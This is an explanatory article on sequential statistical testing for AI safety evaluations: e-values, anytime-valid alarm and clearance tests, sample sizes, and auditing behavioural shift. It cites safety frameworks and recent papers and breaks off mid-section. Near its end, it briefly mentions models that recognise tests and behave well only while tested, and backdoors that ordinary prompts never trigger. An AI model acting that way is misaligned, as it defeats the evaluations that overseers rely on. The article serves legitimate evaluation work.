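# Setting alarm thresholds across a series of AI safety evaluations with sequential guarantees

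## The decision problem and the basic tools

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives over time and may be acted on at any point. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, date its foundations to the 1940s and 1950s and a sharp revival to around 2017. AI developers face a sequential problem when they test successive models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, during training, before release and after it. Such a series of tests is an evaluation stream. After each evaluation, the developer compares a result with a cutoff and raises an alarm, clears the model or continues testing. Each comparison can give the wrong answer by chance, and the probability of at least one error grows with the number of comparisons.

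Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) every two weeks and tests each checkpoint and release candidate on prompts that a safe model should refuse. The developer will tolerate a failure rate of at most 1%. It can't observe the true rate, so it has to decide from counts, such as two failures in 150 attempts on one checkpoint and none in 80 on another. It needs a cutoff to turn these counts into a decision. A cutoff that is strict enough for a single checkpoint may be far too loose when applied to thirty, because each test is another chance of error.

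### Thresholds in current safety frameworks

Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and commits the company to testing for them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine contain commitments on when or how often to evaluate, so repeated evaluation is part of the design. Most of the thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, is reached when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and Magic lean more heavily on benchmark scores.

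The newer documents are not much more quantitative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July 2026 version, says that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. The policy comes closest to a numerical threshold for automated research, where one of two alternative triggers is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly did much to cause. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind (2025) calls early-warning evaluations the core of its risk assessment. These tests have an alert threshold that should flag a model as it nears a dangerous level of capability.

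In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. No company stated its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity, and none set a measurable threshold for its deployment safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and they measure written policies, which may differ from what the companies' evaluation teams do.

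It is hard to derive a cutoff from these documents because they don't give a tolerated probability of harm, which would be the natural starting point for choosing a tolerated probability of error. Some companies may still have an error rate for their repeated evaluations, in the fine print or in internal practice. The closest thing to a general account of practice is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers. According to this account, developers compare a new model with earlier ones already judged safe, some fix in advance the jump in performance that triggers deeper testing, and some are exploring whether results on one training snapshot can stand in for results on the launch candidate. Assessment results "may include error margins or confidence intervals". Such an interval describes the uncertainty in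 one evaluation, so a developer would still need a rule that accounts for repeated evaluations.

### Alarm tests and clearance tests

A statistical test presumes that a claim, called the null hypothesis, is true until the evidence against it is strong enough to reject it. In an alarm test the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, which in the example means that it fails on at most 1% of prompts. The developer raises an alarm only on results that would be very unlikely from a safe model, which caps the probability of a false alarm. The test does not cap the probability of missing a dangerous model, which can be large when there are few prompts. For example, a model that fails on 2% of prompts has about a 36% chance of completing 50 independent prompts without a failure.

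A clearance test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model fails on 1% of prompts or more. The developer clears the model only when the results would be very unlikely from a model that bad. This caps the probability of a false clearance, but not the probability that a perfectly safe model fails to win clearance, which would mean delay and further testing for the developer.

The absence of an alarm is not enough to justify a clearance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of recent reforms in statistics, illustrates the same point with a school district that tries out a reading app. If the trial shows no significant gain, the district cannot conclude that the app does nothing, since a small trial would often miss a real gain. To claim that any gain is negligible, the district must decide beforehand on the largest gain it would call negligible (the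 margin) and then show that the data rule out anything larger. In a clearance test, the margin is the 1% limit, which the developer must fix before seeing the results.

The right direction for a release test depends on which error is worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for deeper assessment, because missing a harmful capability does more harm than running an unnecessary test. That is a reason to use clearance tests for releases and alarm tests for monitoring between them. Anthropic's demand for a strong argument also supports this choice, since it puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. So does a decision OpenAI made in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after evaluations and expert assessments of its forthcoming model Astra, the company concluded that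 it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. People made that judgement, and a formal clearance test would put an error rate on the same kind of reasoning.

A developer can also run both tests on the same results. Some models will then get neither an alarm nor a clearance. If a model's failure rate is exactly 1%, both null hypotheses are true, so it will usually get neither however many prompts the developer adds.

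### Many looks and many evaluations

Error accumulates in two ways, and they need different remedies.

The developer may look at one evaluation many times. She scores a batch of answers, finds the result suggestive but not decisive, runs another batch and looks again. This is common in science. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 trials of the reading app in which the app had no effect, and examined each trial after every ten pupils per group, up to a thousand, for a total of 100 looks. Their naive rule declared an effect at the first look with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed.) This rule produced a false positive in 19.5%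 of the trials by the tenth look and in 37.6% by the last. A single test at the end produced one in 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. The 37.6% figure is specific to that schedule of looks in a simulated school trial and does not transfer to an AI evaluation. But repeated looks would cause false positives there for the same reason, since each additional look is another opportunity for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by chance.

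The other kind of repetition runs across evaluations. Suppose the developer looks only once at each of twenty models, in twenty independent tests with a 5% error rate apiece, and suppose the null hypothesis is true every time. Each test avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95, and all twenty avoid it with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The probability of at least one false rejection is therefore

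$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

With independent tests at level 0.05, the probability of at least one false rejection when every null hypothesis is true is 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty, and 92% for fifty. A developer who runs alarm tests on twenty safe models will therefore probably halt at least one unnecessarily, and one who runs clearance tests on twenty unsafe models will probably release at least one. The expected number of false rejections in twenty tests is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ whether or not the tests are independent, but the 64% figure requires independence.

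Even if each test stays valid under repeated looks, twenty tests with a 5% error bound each can together have a 64% chance of at least one false rejection. The developer therefore also needs a rule that covers the whole series and limits either the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false rejection anywhere) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of rejections that are false). Such rules use tests that are valid for a single model at any moment, and the standard way to build these tests is by betting against the null hypothesis.

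### Evidence as winnings

A bettor who doubts the null hypothesis could buy a ticket for one unit of money before each observation. The ticket's payoff depends on the outcome and is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is at most the price of the ticket. Large winnings are evidence against the null hypothesis because they would be unlikely if it were true.

The payoff of such a ticket is an e-value. In the definition that Ramdas and colleagues give, an e-value is a nonnegative score $E$ with

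$$\mathbb{E}_P[E] \le 1 \quad \text{for every probability distribution } P \text{ that the null hypothesis allows.}$$

For the alarm test with its 1% limit, suppose the bettor suspects that the model fails on 5% of prompts. She can buy a ticket that pays her probability of the outcome divided by the null's probability, which is $0.05/0.01 = 5$ if the model fails on the next prompt and $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$ if it passes. If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected payoff is $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.96 \approx 1$, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate the expected payoff is less than 1, so she can't expect to profit from any model within the limit.

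She starts with 1 and stakes everything on each ticket, so her wealth after $t$ observations is the product of the payoffs, $M_t = S_1 S_2 \cdots S_t$. If the model fails on the 8th, 21st and 30th prompts and passes the rest, her wealth is about 3.7 after the first failure, 11 after the second and 41 after the third, and it falls by 4% with each pass.

Wealth of this kind is a supermartingale under the null hypothesis: given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present value,

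$$\mathbb{E}_P[M_t \mid \text{the past}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

When equality holds, the process is a martingale. The single-step bound also implies that if the bettor stops by a rule that uses only what she has seen so far, her expected wealth when she stops is at most 1. A running score that is an e-value under any such stopping rule is called an e-process.

Every wealth process in such a game is an e-process, but some e-processes are not the wealth from any single game. A null hypothesis may allow so many distributions that no ticket that is fair or worse under all of them has any chance of growing. Ramdas and colleagues describe a solution in which the bettor plays many games in parallel on the same outcomes, one against each distribution, and reports only her lowest wealth. Whichever of these distributions is true, her reported wealth never exceeds her wealth in the game against it, so the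 expected value of her reported wealth is at most 1.

The guarantee against false alarms holds for any choice of tickets, but the chance of catching a dangerous model depends heavily on that choice. If the failure rate really is 5%, the tickets above, which pay the ratio of the two probabilities, maximise the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth, as Ramdas and colleagues explain. The bettor then needs between 73 and 112 prompts on average to multiply her money by 20. If the true rate is 2%, the model is still over the limit, but her wealth tends to shrink because failures are too rare to make up for the 4% she loses on every pass. These tickets break even at a rate of about 2.5%. She can hedge by splitting her starting money among several suspected rates, which is called the method of mixtures. She can also do without a suspected rate and choose her bets for the least favourable sequence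 of outcomes. She should never stake everything on one outcome, because a bettor with no money left cannot profit from later evidence, however strong it is.

### Ville's inequality and the cutoff

How much money is enough? The answer is a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If $M$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, then for any $c \ge 1$

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

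To prove the bound, suppose the bettor follows her strategy until her wealth first reaches the target $c$, then stops betting. Not betting leaves her expected wealth unchanged, so it is still at most 1 after any fixed number $n$ of rounds. Her wealth is at least $c$ if she has reached the target by round $n$ and at least zero otherwise, so her expected wealth is at least $c$ times the probability that she has reached the target. Hence $c \cdot P(\text{target reached by round } n) \le 1$, and the probability is at most $1/c$. This bound is the same for every $n$, so the probability that she ever reaches the target is also at most $1/c$.

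The developer sets $c = 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error probability she will accept. If she rejects the null hypothesis when her wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, her probability of rejecting a true null is at most $\alpha$. The cutoff is 20 for $\alpha$ = 5% and 100 for 1%. The bettor in the example crosses 20 at the 30th prompt, which sets off the alarm. The alarm stays on even if her wealth later falls, because the inequality applies to the highest wealth she ever reaches. The same cutoff works for any e-process. Such a test is anytime-valid, meaning its error bound holds however often the developer inspects the results and for whatever reason she stops.

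In practice the error rate is often well below the bound. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process with a cutoff of 20 gave false positives in 2.2% of trials, compared with 37.6% for the naive rule. They attribute the gap between 2.2% and 5% to the trial's design. The inequality covers monitoring that never ends, but each trial stopped at a thousand pupils per group. The process could also cross 20 and fall back between two looks, and part of the bettor's money was bet on effects far from any that occurred. Ramdas and colleagues add overshoot as another reason. In the example, wealth jumped from 8 to 41, but the proof uses only the fact that it reached at least 20.

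The e-process detects real effects more slowly than a conventional test. When Patra and Jha gave the app a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had found it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a conventional test planned for exactly that sample size would find it in 52%. By 400 pupils per group, the rates were 48% and about 81%. The e-process reached 92% by 1,000. Slower detection makes safe models wait longer in a clearance test and lets a dangerous model run longer before anyone notices in an alarm test. The 5% bound does not limit how long the dangerous model runs.

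### The condition on every bet

All of this rests on one assumption. Under the null hypothesis, each bet must be fair or unfavourable given everything seen so far:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[S_t \mid \text{the past}] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } P \text{ in the null hypothesis.}$$

In the example, this means that a safe model's chance of failing on the next prompt is at most 1%, whatever has happened so far. The bettor must also choose her ticket before the outcome is known. A developer who collects 500 answers and then decides what order to score them in, or which bets to place on them, loses the guarantee.

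Independent outcomes with a constant failure rate of at most 1% meet the condition, but neither independence nor a constant rate is required. The failure rate may drift from prompt to prompt, and a tester may choose her next prompt based on the last answer and adjust her bets as she learns, as long as the chance of failure, given the history, never exceeds 1%. An average failure rate of 1% is not enough. If failures come in clusters, the prompt after a failure is a favourable bet, and the bettor's wealth can grow large even though the model is within the limit on average.

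The condition also allows the observations to come from different models. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the bettor can switch to a different experiment on the next round and keep her winnings. A developer could therefore carry one running wealth from checkpoint to checkpoint to test the null hypothesis that every model in the stream is safe. A cutoff of 20 would limit the chance of a false alarm over the entire stream to 5%. An alarm would be evidence against the claim that all the models are safe, but it would not identify which model is unsafe.

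## Testing whether one model's failure rate is low enough

To clear a model, a developer must distinguish a failure rate just over her limit from one safely below it. If the limit is 1%, a model with either rate passes almost every prompt, so each passed prompt is weak evidence and she needs hundreds of them.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely show with any rigour that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. They treat the second claim as a clearance test. Each trial is an attempt at a dangerous task. A success at the task is the bad outcome, so it plays the part that a failure plays on a refusal prompt. If $p$ is the true rate of bad outcomes and $p_0$ is the limit, the hypotheses are

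$$H_0: p \ge p_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p < p_0.$$

The developer runs $n$ independent trials and counts $k$ bad outcomes. The exact test for such counts uses the probability that a model exactly at the limit would do at least this well, and rejects the null hypothesis if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^i (1-p_0)^{n-i} \le \alpha.$$

A model with a failure rate above the limit would do this well even less often, so the bound covers the whole null hypothesis. The formula is exact for any number of trials, which matters because the usual bell-curve approximations are poor when bad outcomes are rare.

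With a limit of 1%, an error rate of 5% and no bad outcomes, the sum is $0.99^n$, which first drops below 0.05 at 299 trials. Allowing one bad outcome raises the requirement to 473 trials, but good models pass the longer plan more often. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 299-trial plan about 74% of the time and the 473-trial plan about 92% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, still half the limit, the figures are only 22% and 32%.

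An evaluation can also be too small to clear a model, whatever its result. Fifty trials without a bad outcome rule out only rates above about 5.8%, so fifty trials can't clear a model at the 1% limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

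The developer must choose one plan before she starts. Suppose she intends to run 299 trials, sees one bad outcome, and extends the run to 473, hoping to see no more. Either plan alone keeps false clearances below 5%, but the option to extend gives a model exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its pass rate to 7.6%.

A sequential test removes this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. The developer chooses a second, lower rate that she considers clearly acceptable. After each trial, she multiplies a running ratio by the outcome's probability at the acceptable rate divided by its probability at the limit. She clears the model if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. In their analysis, this gives the same guarantees as the fixed-size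 test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Because that figure is a best-case average, a particular evaluation may save much less or need more trials than the fixed-size test.

They also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test has a 0.5% error rate, and a run without failures must last 528 trials instead of 299. The developer needs this correction if she wants to publish ten separate claims of absence with at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. If she only uses the tests to decide on release, and releases the model only when all ten clear it, she can skip the correction, because a wrongful release would require a false clearance on every capability that is over its limit, and the chance of a false clearance on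 any one of them is at most 5%.

### A clearance test by hand

The same test can be run as a bet against the null hypothesis that the model fails on at least 1% of prompts. The developer's wealth starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda(0.01 - X),$$

where $X$ is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes, and $\lambda$ is the size of her bet. If the model's chance of failing is $p$, the expected multiplier is $1 + \lambda(0.01 - p)$. This is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at least 0.01, so by Ville's inequality she can clear the model when her wealth reaches 20 and keep false clearances at or below 5%.

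Her bet cannot exceed $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$, since a failure would then push her wealth below zero. At this maximum, each pass multiplies her wealth by $1/0.99$, or about 1.0101. She reaches 20 after

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(1/0.99)} \approx 298.1$$

passes, which means 299 prompts. The exact test gave the same number because it solves the same equation. But a single failure takes all her wealth. A model that fails on only 0.1% of prompts would ruin her in this way about 26% of the time.

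With half the maximum bet, a pass multiplies her wealth by about 1.00505 and a failure halves it. A clean run must now last 595 prompts ($\ln 20 / \ln 1.00505 \approx 594.7$). To make up for a failure, she has to double her wealth, which takes about 138 passes ($\ln 2 / \ln 1.00505 \approx 137.6$).

| Failures seen | Prompts in a fixed plan that allows this many | Prompts to clear with half the maximum bet |
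|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 872 |

In the fixed plan, the developer must pick her row before testing. With the half bet, she can start without knowing how many failures she will see, check the results after every answer, and stop when she likes. The half bet needs 244 to 296 more prompts than the fixed plan in the cases shown.

The number of prompts needed to clear a good model depends on its failure rate. With the half bet, the average is about 690 for a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts and about 1,940 for one that fails on 0.5%. If the failure rate is above about 0.72% but still within the limit, her wealth tends to shrink, so she may never clear the model. A different bet would change these figures, and choosing the best one is a separate problem.

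The bound also depends on how she picks the prompts. If she draws each one at random from the pool that the claim is about, an unsafe model has at least a 1% chance of failing on each one. If she starts choosing easier prompts, that chance can fall below 1%, which turns the bet in her favour, and she may clear a model that is well over the limit. Repeated answers to one prompt also do not count as new draws.

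### A cutoff derived from costs

The 5% in these examples is a convention, and a developer might reasonably want a stricter figure for bioweapons than for rude replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the cutoff from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The model has either an elevated harm rate $p_u$ or an acceptable one, $r p_u$, where $r$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Before the test, the developer holds some odds $O_0$ that the rate is elevated rather than acceptable. The test result changes these odds to

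$$O_1 = O_0 \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{elevated})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{acceptable})}.$$

Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model is unsafe, times the cost of deploying it, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the cost of delay. Rearranged, this means $O_1 \le 1/L$, and so the result must satisfy

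$$\Lambda \le \tau = \frac{1}{L O_0}.$$

For $n$ independent trials without a harmful output, $\Lambda = [(1-p_u)/(1-rp_u)]^n$. Solving for $n$ gives the sample size, which for small rates is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so $\tau = 0.01$. With $r = 0.5$, the regulator needs 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

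The choice of $r$ has a large effect on these numbers. If an acceptable model never failed, $r$ would be 0, and the regulator would need only 459 clean trials at the 1% rate. Kaur instead sets $r = 1/2$, so that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. Such a model would get through 915 trials without a failure only about 1% of the time. Because a run without failures is then unlikely for either model, it takes about twice as many trials to make one a hundred times less likely for the unsafe model than for the acceptable one. In the formula, the factor $1-r$ halves the denominator.

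The rule is closely related to the hand-worked test. The half bet multiplies wealth by the ratio of the outcome's probability at a 0.5% failure rate to its probability at 1%, so the developer's wealth is $1/\Lambda$ when $r = 0.5$. Kaur's regulator clears the model when that wealth reaches $L O_0 = 100$ instead of 20. If she applies the cutoff after every prompt, her chance of a false clearance is therefore at most 1%, whether or not her starting odds were sensible. The same calculation covers runs with failures. By Kaur's figures, one harmful output in 520 trials still favors the 0.5% rate over the 1% rate, because the expected number at 1% is about five.

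The rule's weakness is that the number of trials it requires depends heavily on $O_0$. A developer who thinks her model is nine times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe needs 478 clean trials at the 1% rate, while a sceptic who thinks the reverse needs 1,351. The company with the most to gain from a release may also be the most confident, so an outside body would have to set the odds, or at least a floor for them. When the harm is catastrophic, the loss ratio is no easier to agree on than the odds. Still, the rule makes both judgements explicit, which a 5% error rate does not.

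For very rare harms, no choice of costs helps much. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, they cannot get evidence that even halves the odds of elevated risk for harm rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, since nobody has measured these rates well. For a category that rare, the developer would need another kind of evidence, such as a more discriminating way of provoking the behaviour.

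### Comparing a changed model with its baseline

A developer who fine-tunes a model that has already passed its evaluations may want to know only whether the model's behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) built an alarm test for this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so a regulator could also use it to check that a deployed model still behaves like the certified version.

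The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity, say. She then bets that she can tell the two sets of scores apart. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on earlier prompts only, as the guarantee requires, places the bet. If the baseline's score is $b_t$ and the current model's is $b'_t$, her wealth is multiplied by

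$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of change she is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest average gap between the two models' scores that any network of the chosen kind could detect. Under the null hypothesis, this gap is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$, which is never more than 1. The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, which keeps the multiplier positive. She raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 20.

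In their strictest experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to zero. They took three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and fine-tuned away their safety training, saving ten damaged checkpoints of each. They tested every checkpoint 48 times on up to 2,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test raised an alarm in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts as the damage grew. They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of 4,000 prompts, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

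Zero tolerance is often too strict, because even a change in sampling settings shifts the scores a little. The researchers therefore set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the estimated gap between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and tested five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and translation. The test flagged all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance from the baseline, the test flagged it less often, as it should. One version had three false alarms in 24 runs (12.5%) at two tolerance settings. This is weak evidence against the 5% bound, since three or more would occur about 12% of the time at a true rate of 5%. The true distance is also an estimate, so some of these alarms may have been correct.

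An alarm from this test means that the behaviour changed, for better or worse. In a second experiment, the researchers compared translations by Llama 3 with those by Aya-23, which translates much better. They set the tolerance to the difference that a few worked examples in the prompt would make, and the test flagged Aya-23 in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. A developer who cares only about deterioration would have to check the scores after an alarm or design a one-sided bet.

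She learns less from the absence of an alarm. The test will eventually detect any change beyond the tolerance if the network learns well enough, but there is no guarantee of how soon. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger that ordinary prompts never contain. They suggest using the test as a screen to decide when to run a full evaluation. Their results support that use for toxicity in small models from 2024. They did not test dangerous capabilities, for which a score from 0 to 1 may be hard to define.

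### Choosing test cases during the audit

Human testers usually notice a weak answer, try similar questions, and stop once they are convinced, rather than work through a fixed list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such testers can validly conclude from their cases, which often number only 10 to 50.

Their audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that the system has no failure mode, meaning its accuracy is at least some threshold in every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 5% of the inputs. Rejecting it means the auditor has found evidence of a failure mode. The "auditor's null" is that her search strategy will home in on a failure mode within a budget of $m$ cases. Rejecting it means the system has passed her audit.

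To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the system's error rate there is higher than the threshold allows. She can choose the next subgroup however she likes, because the model's null covers every subgroup she could pick. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and she bets on 75%. A wrong answer multiplies her wealth by $0.25/0.15 \approx 1.67$ and a right answer by $0.75/0.85 \approx 0.88$. If the system gets only half of the answers right in the subgroups she picks, her wealth reaches 20 after about 16 to 18 answers on average. So few cases are enough because failures are common and their rate is far above the 15% allowed, whereas twenty prompts could not show that a model's failure rate is below 1%.

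The researchers' best betting scheme also updates its estimate of the likely accuracy after each case. It spreads its stake over different starting times so that early cases, when the auditor is still searching, do not weaken the later evidence.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before case $m$, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the rest of her budget. From case $m$ on, correct answers in the subgroups she picks count as evidence that she has not found one.

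One test of the method used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In three scenarios the simulated system was weak in chemistry, with accuracy as low as 25–40% in the worst, and in a fourth it had no failure mode. The threshold was 85%, the error rate was 5%, and the maximum was 250 cases. Each setting was run 100 times. No method reported a failure mode in the scenario without one. Adaptive auditors found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An "oracle" auditor, which was given the location of the weakness at the start, needed only about 15–25 cases.

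The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without prior information about which they were, and the same betting scheme again had the highest power among the adaptive methods. This evidence comes from medical software whose failures were easy to see, and a frontier model that hides a rare dangerous behaviour would be much harder to audit.

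A system can pass because the auditor failed to find its weakness. This happened often in the GPQA simulations when auditors followed fixed plans. Such a pass is not an error under the 5% bound, because when a system has a weakness that the auditor's strategy misses, both null hypotheses are false and rejecting either one is formally correct. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass amounts to robustness across all sufficiently large subgroups if the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually and her budget grows without limit. With a real budget, how much a pass shows depends on how well the auditor searches, and they leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work.

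The audit also does not estimate an average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately searches for failures. An evaluator who wants an average can still choose questions adaptively if she knows the probability with which she picked each one and corrects for it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) does this for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative. The resulting interval for the accuracy remains valid after every question. But in the paper's experiments, picking questions at random sometimes narrowed the interval faster than the more sophisticated rules did. Random prompts are therefore a reasonable default for a clearance test on an average rate, and the adaptive search belongs in a separate alarm test.

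### From the tested prompts to real use

Even if the test that clears a model has a tiny error rate, its result applies only to the failure rate under one grader, one source of prompts and one method of eliciting the model's capabilities. Changing any of these changes the true failure rate, even though the model is the same.

If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, a model that fails on just under 2% of prompts will appear to meet the 1% limit, and testing more prompts will not correct this. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and can make a rare category feasible to test, though the result then applies to the broader category.

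Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, matters most when the developer wants to show that a capability is absent. A clean result is weak evidence if the testers would also have failed to elicit the behaviour from a model known to have it. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, in which the testers run their procedure on such a model and report how often it succeeds. They also need to know how often it succeeds against an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so each failed campaign multiplies the evidence for safety by nine. Three failed campaigns would satisfy the regulator who wanted 915 clean prompts. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure would provide no evidence of safety.

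These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate. The Frontier Model Forum lists proper elicitation, consistent protocols and appropriate controls among the requirements for a valid assessment.

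Evaluators also test substitutes for the harm they care about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who can't test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can test whether the model helps with a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. The failure rate on the exam is evidence about the bioweapon risk only to the extent that the two are correlated, and none of the tests above measures that correlation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about standard test sets. A model's score supports predictions about other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set, and the model may do much better at them than it did in the evaluation.

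Test prompts can differ greatly from real use, even for ordinary harmful requests. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 in textual similarity with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. It does show that good benchmark results can't establish good behaviour in everyday traffic without a further assumption about how the two are related. A model that fails mainly on a kind of request the benchmark hardly contains can pass the test and still fail often in use.

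Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, have begun to study mathematically whether a finite set of tests can support a claim about a much larger family of tasks. They find that it can under some conditions on how the tasks are related, and that the number of samples needed to test in several environments depends on how much the environments differ. Test results are even weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognise a test, since it may behave well only while being tested.

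## Betting strategies built for the worst sequence of outcomes

In the hand-worked clearance test, the developer bet half the maximum because betting the full maximum would have ruined her at the first failure. The risk of ruin is a reason to bet less than the maximum, but it doesn't determine how much less. One way to choose the amount is to imagine an opponent who knows her strategy and picks the outcomes that hurt her most, then find the bets that do best against him, which is called a minimax strategy. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Unconstrained Linear Optimization* (McMahan, 2013) solves a betting game of this kind exactly, and McMahan and Abernethy published a more general treatment under the same title.

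### The betting game

The game lasts for a known number of rounds $T$, called the horizon. In round $t$, the bettor stakes an amount $w_t$, the opponent chooses an outcome $g_t$ between −1 and 1, and the bettor's wealth changes by $w_t g_t$.

In an alarm test that compares a new checkpoint with a model already in use, the developer sends each prompt to both models. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote which answer scores both for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the outcome is the new model's score minus the old one's. The null hypothesis is that the expected outcome is at most zero, whatever has happened so far. The bettor wins money when the new model's answer scores as more harmful.

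Let $G = g_1 + \dots + g_T$ be the sum of the outcomes. No strategy can guarantee a profit on every sequence, because the opponent can make any single bet lose. The bettor can do well on some sequences only by doing worse on others. McMahan expresses this trade-off as a target for the bettor's final wealth that depends on $G$. He looks for a target that is never negative, grows exponentially with $G$, and requires a fixed starting sum however long the game lasts.

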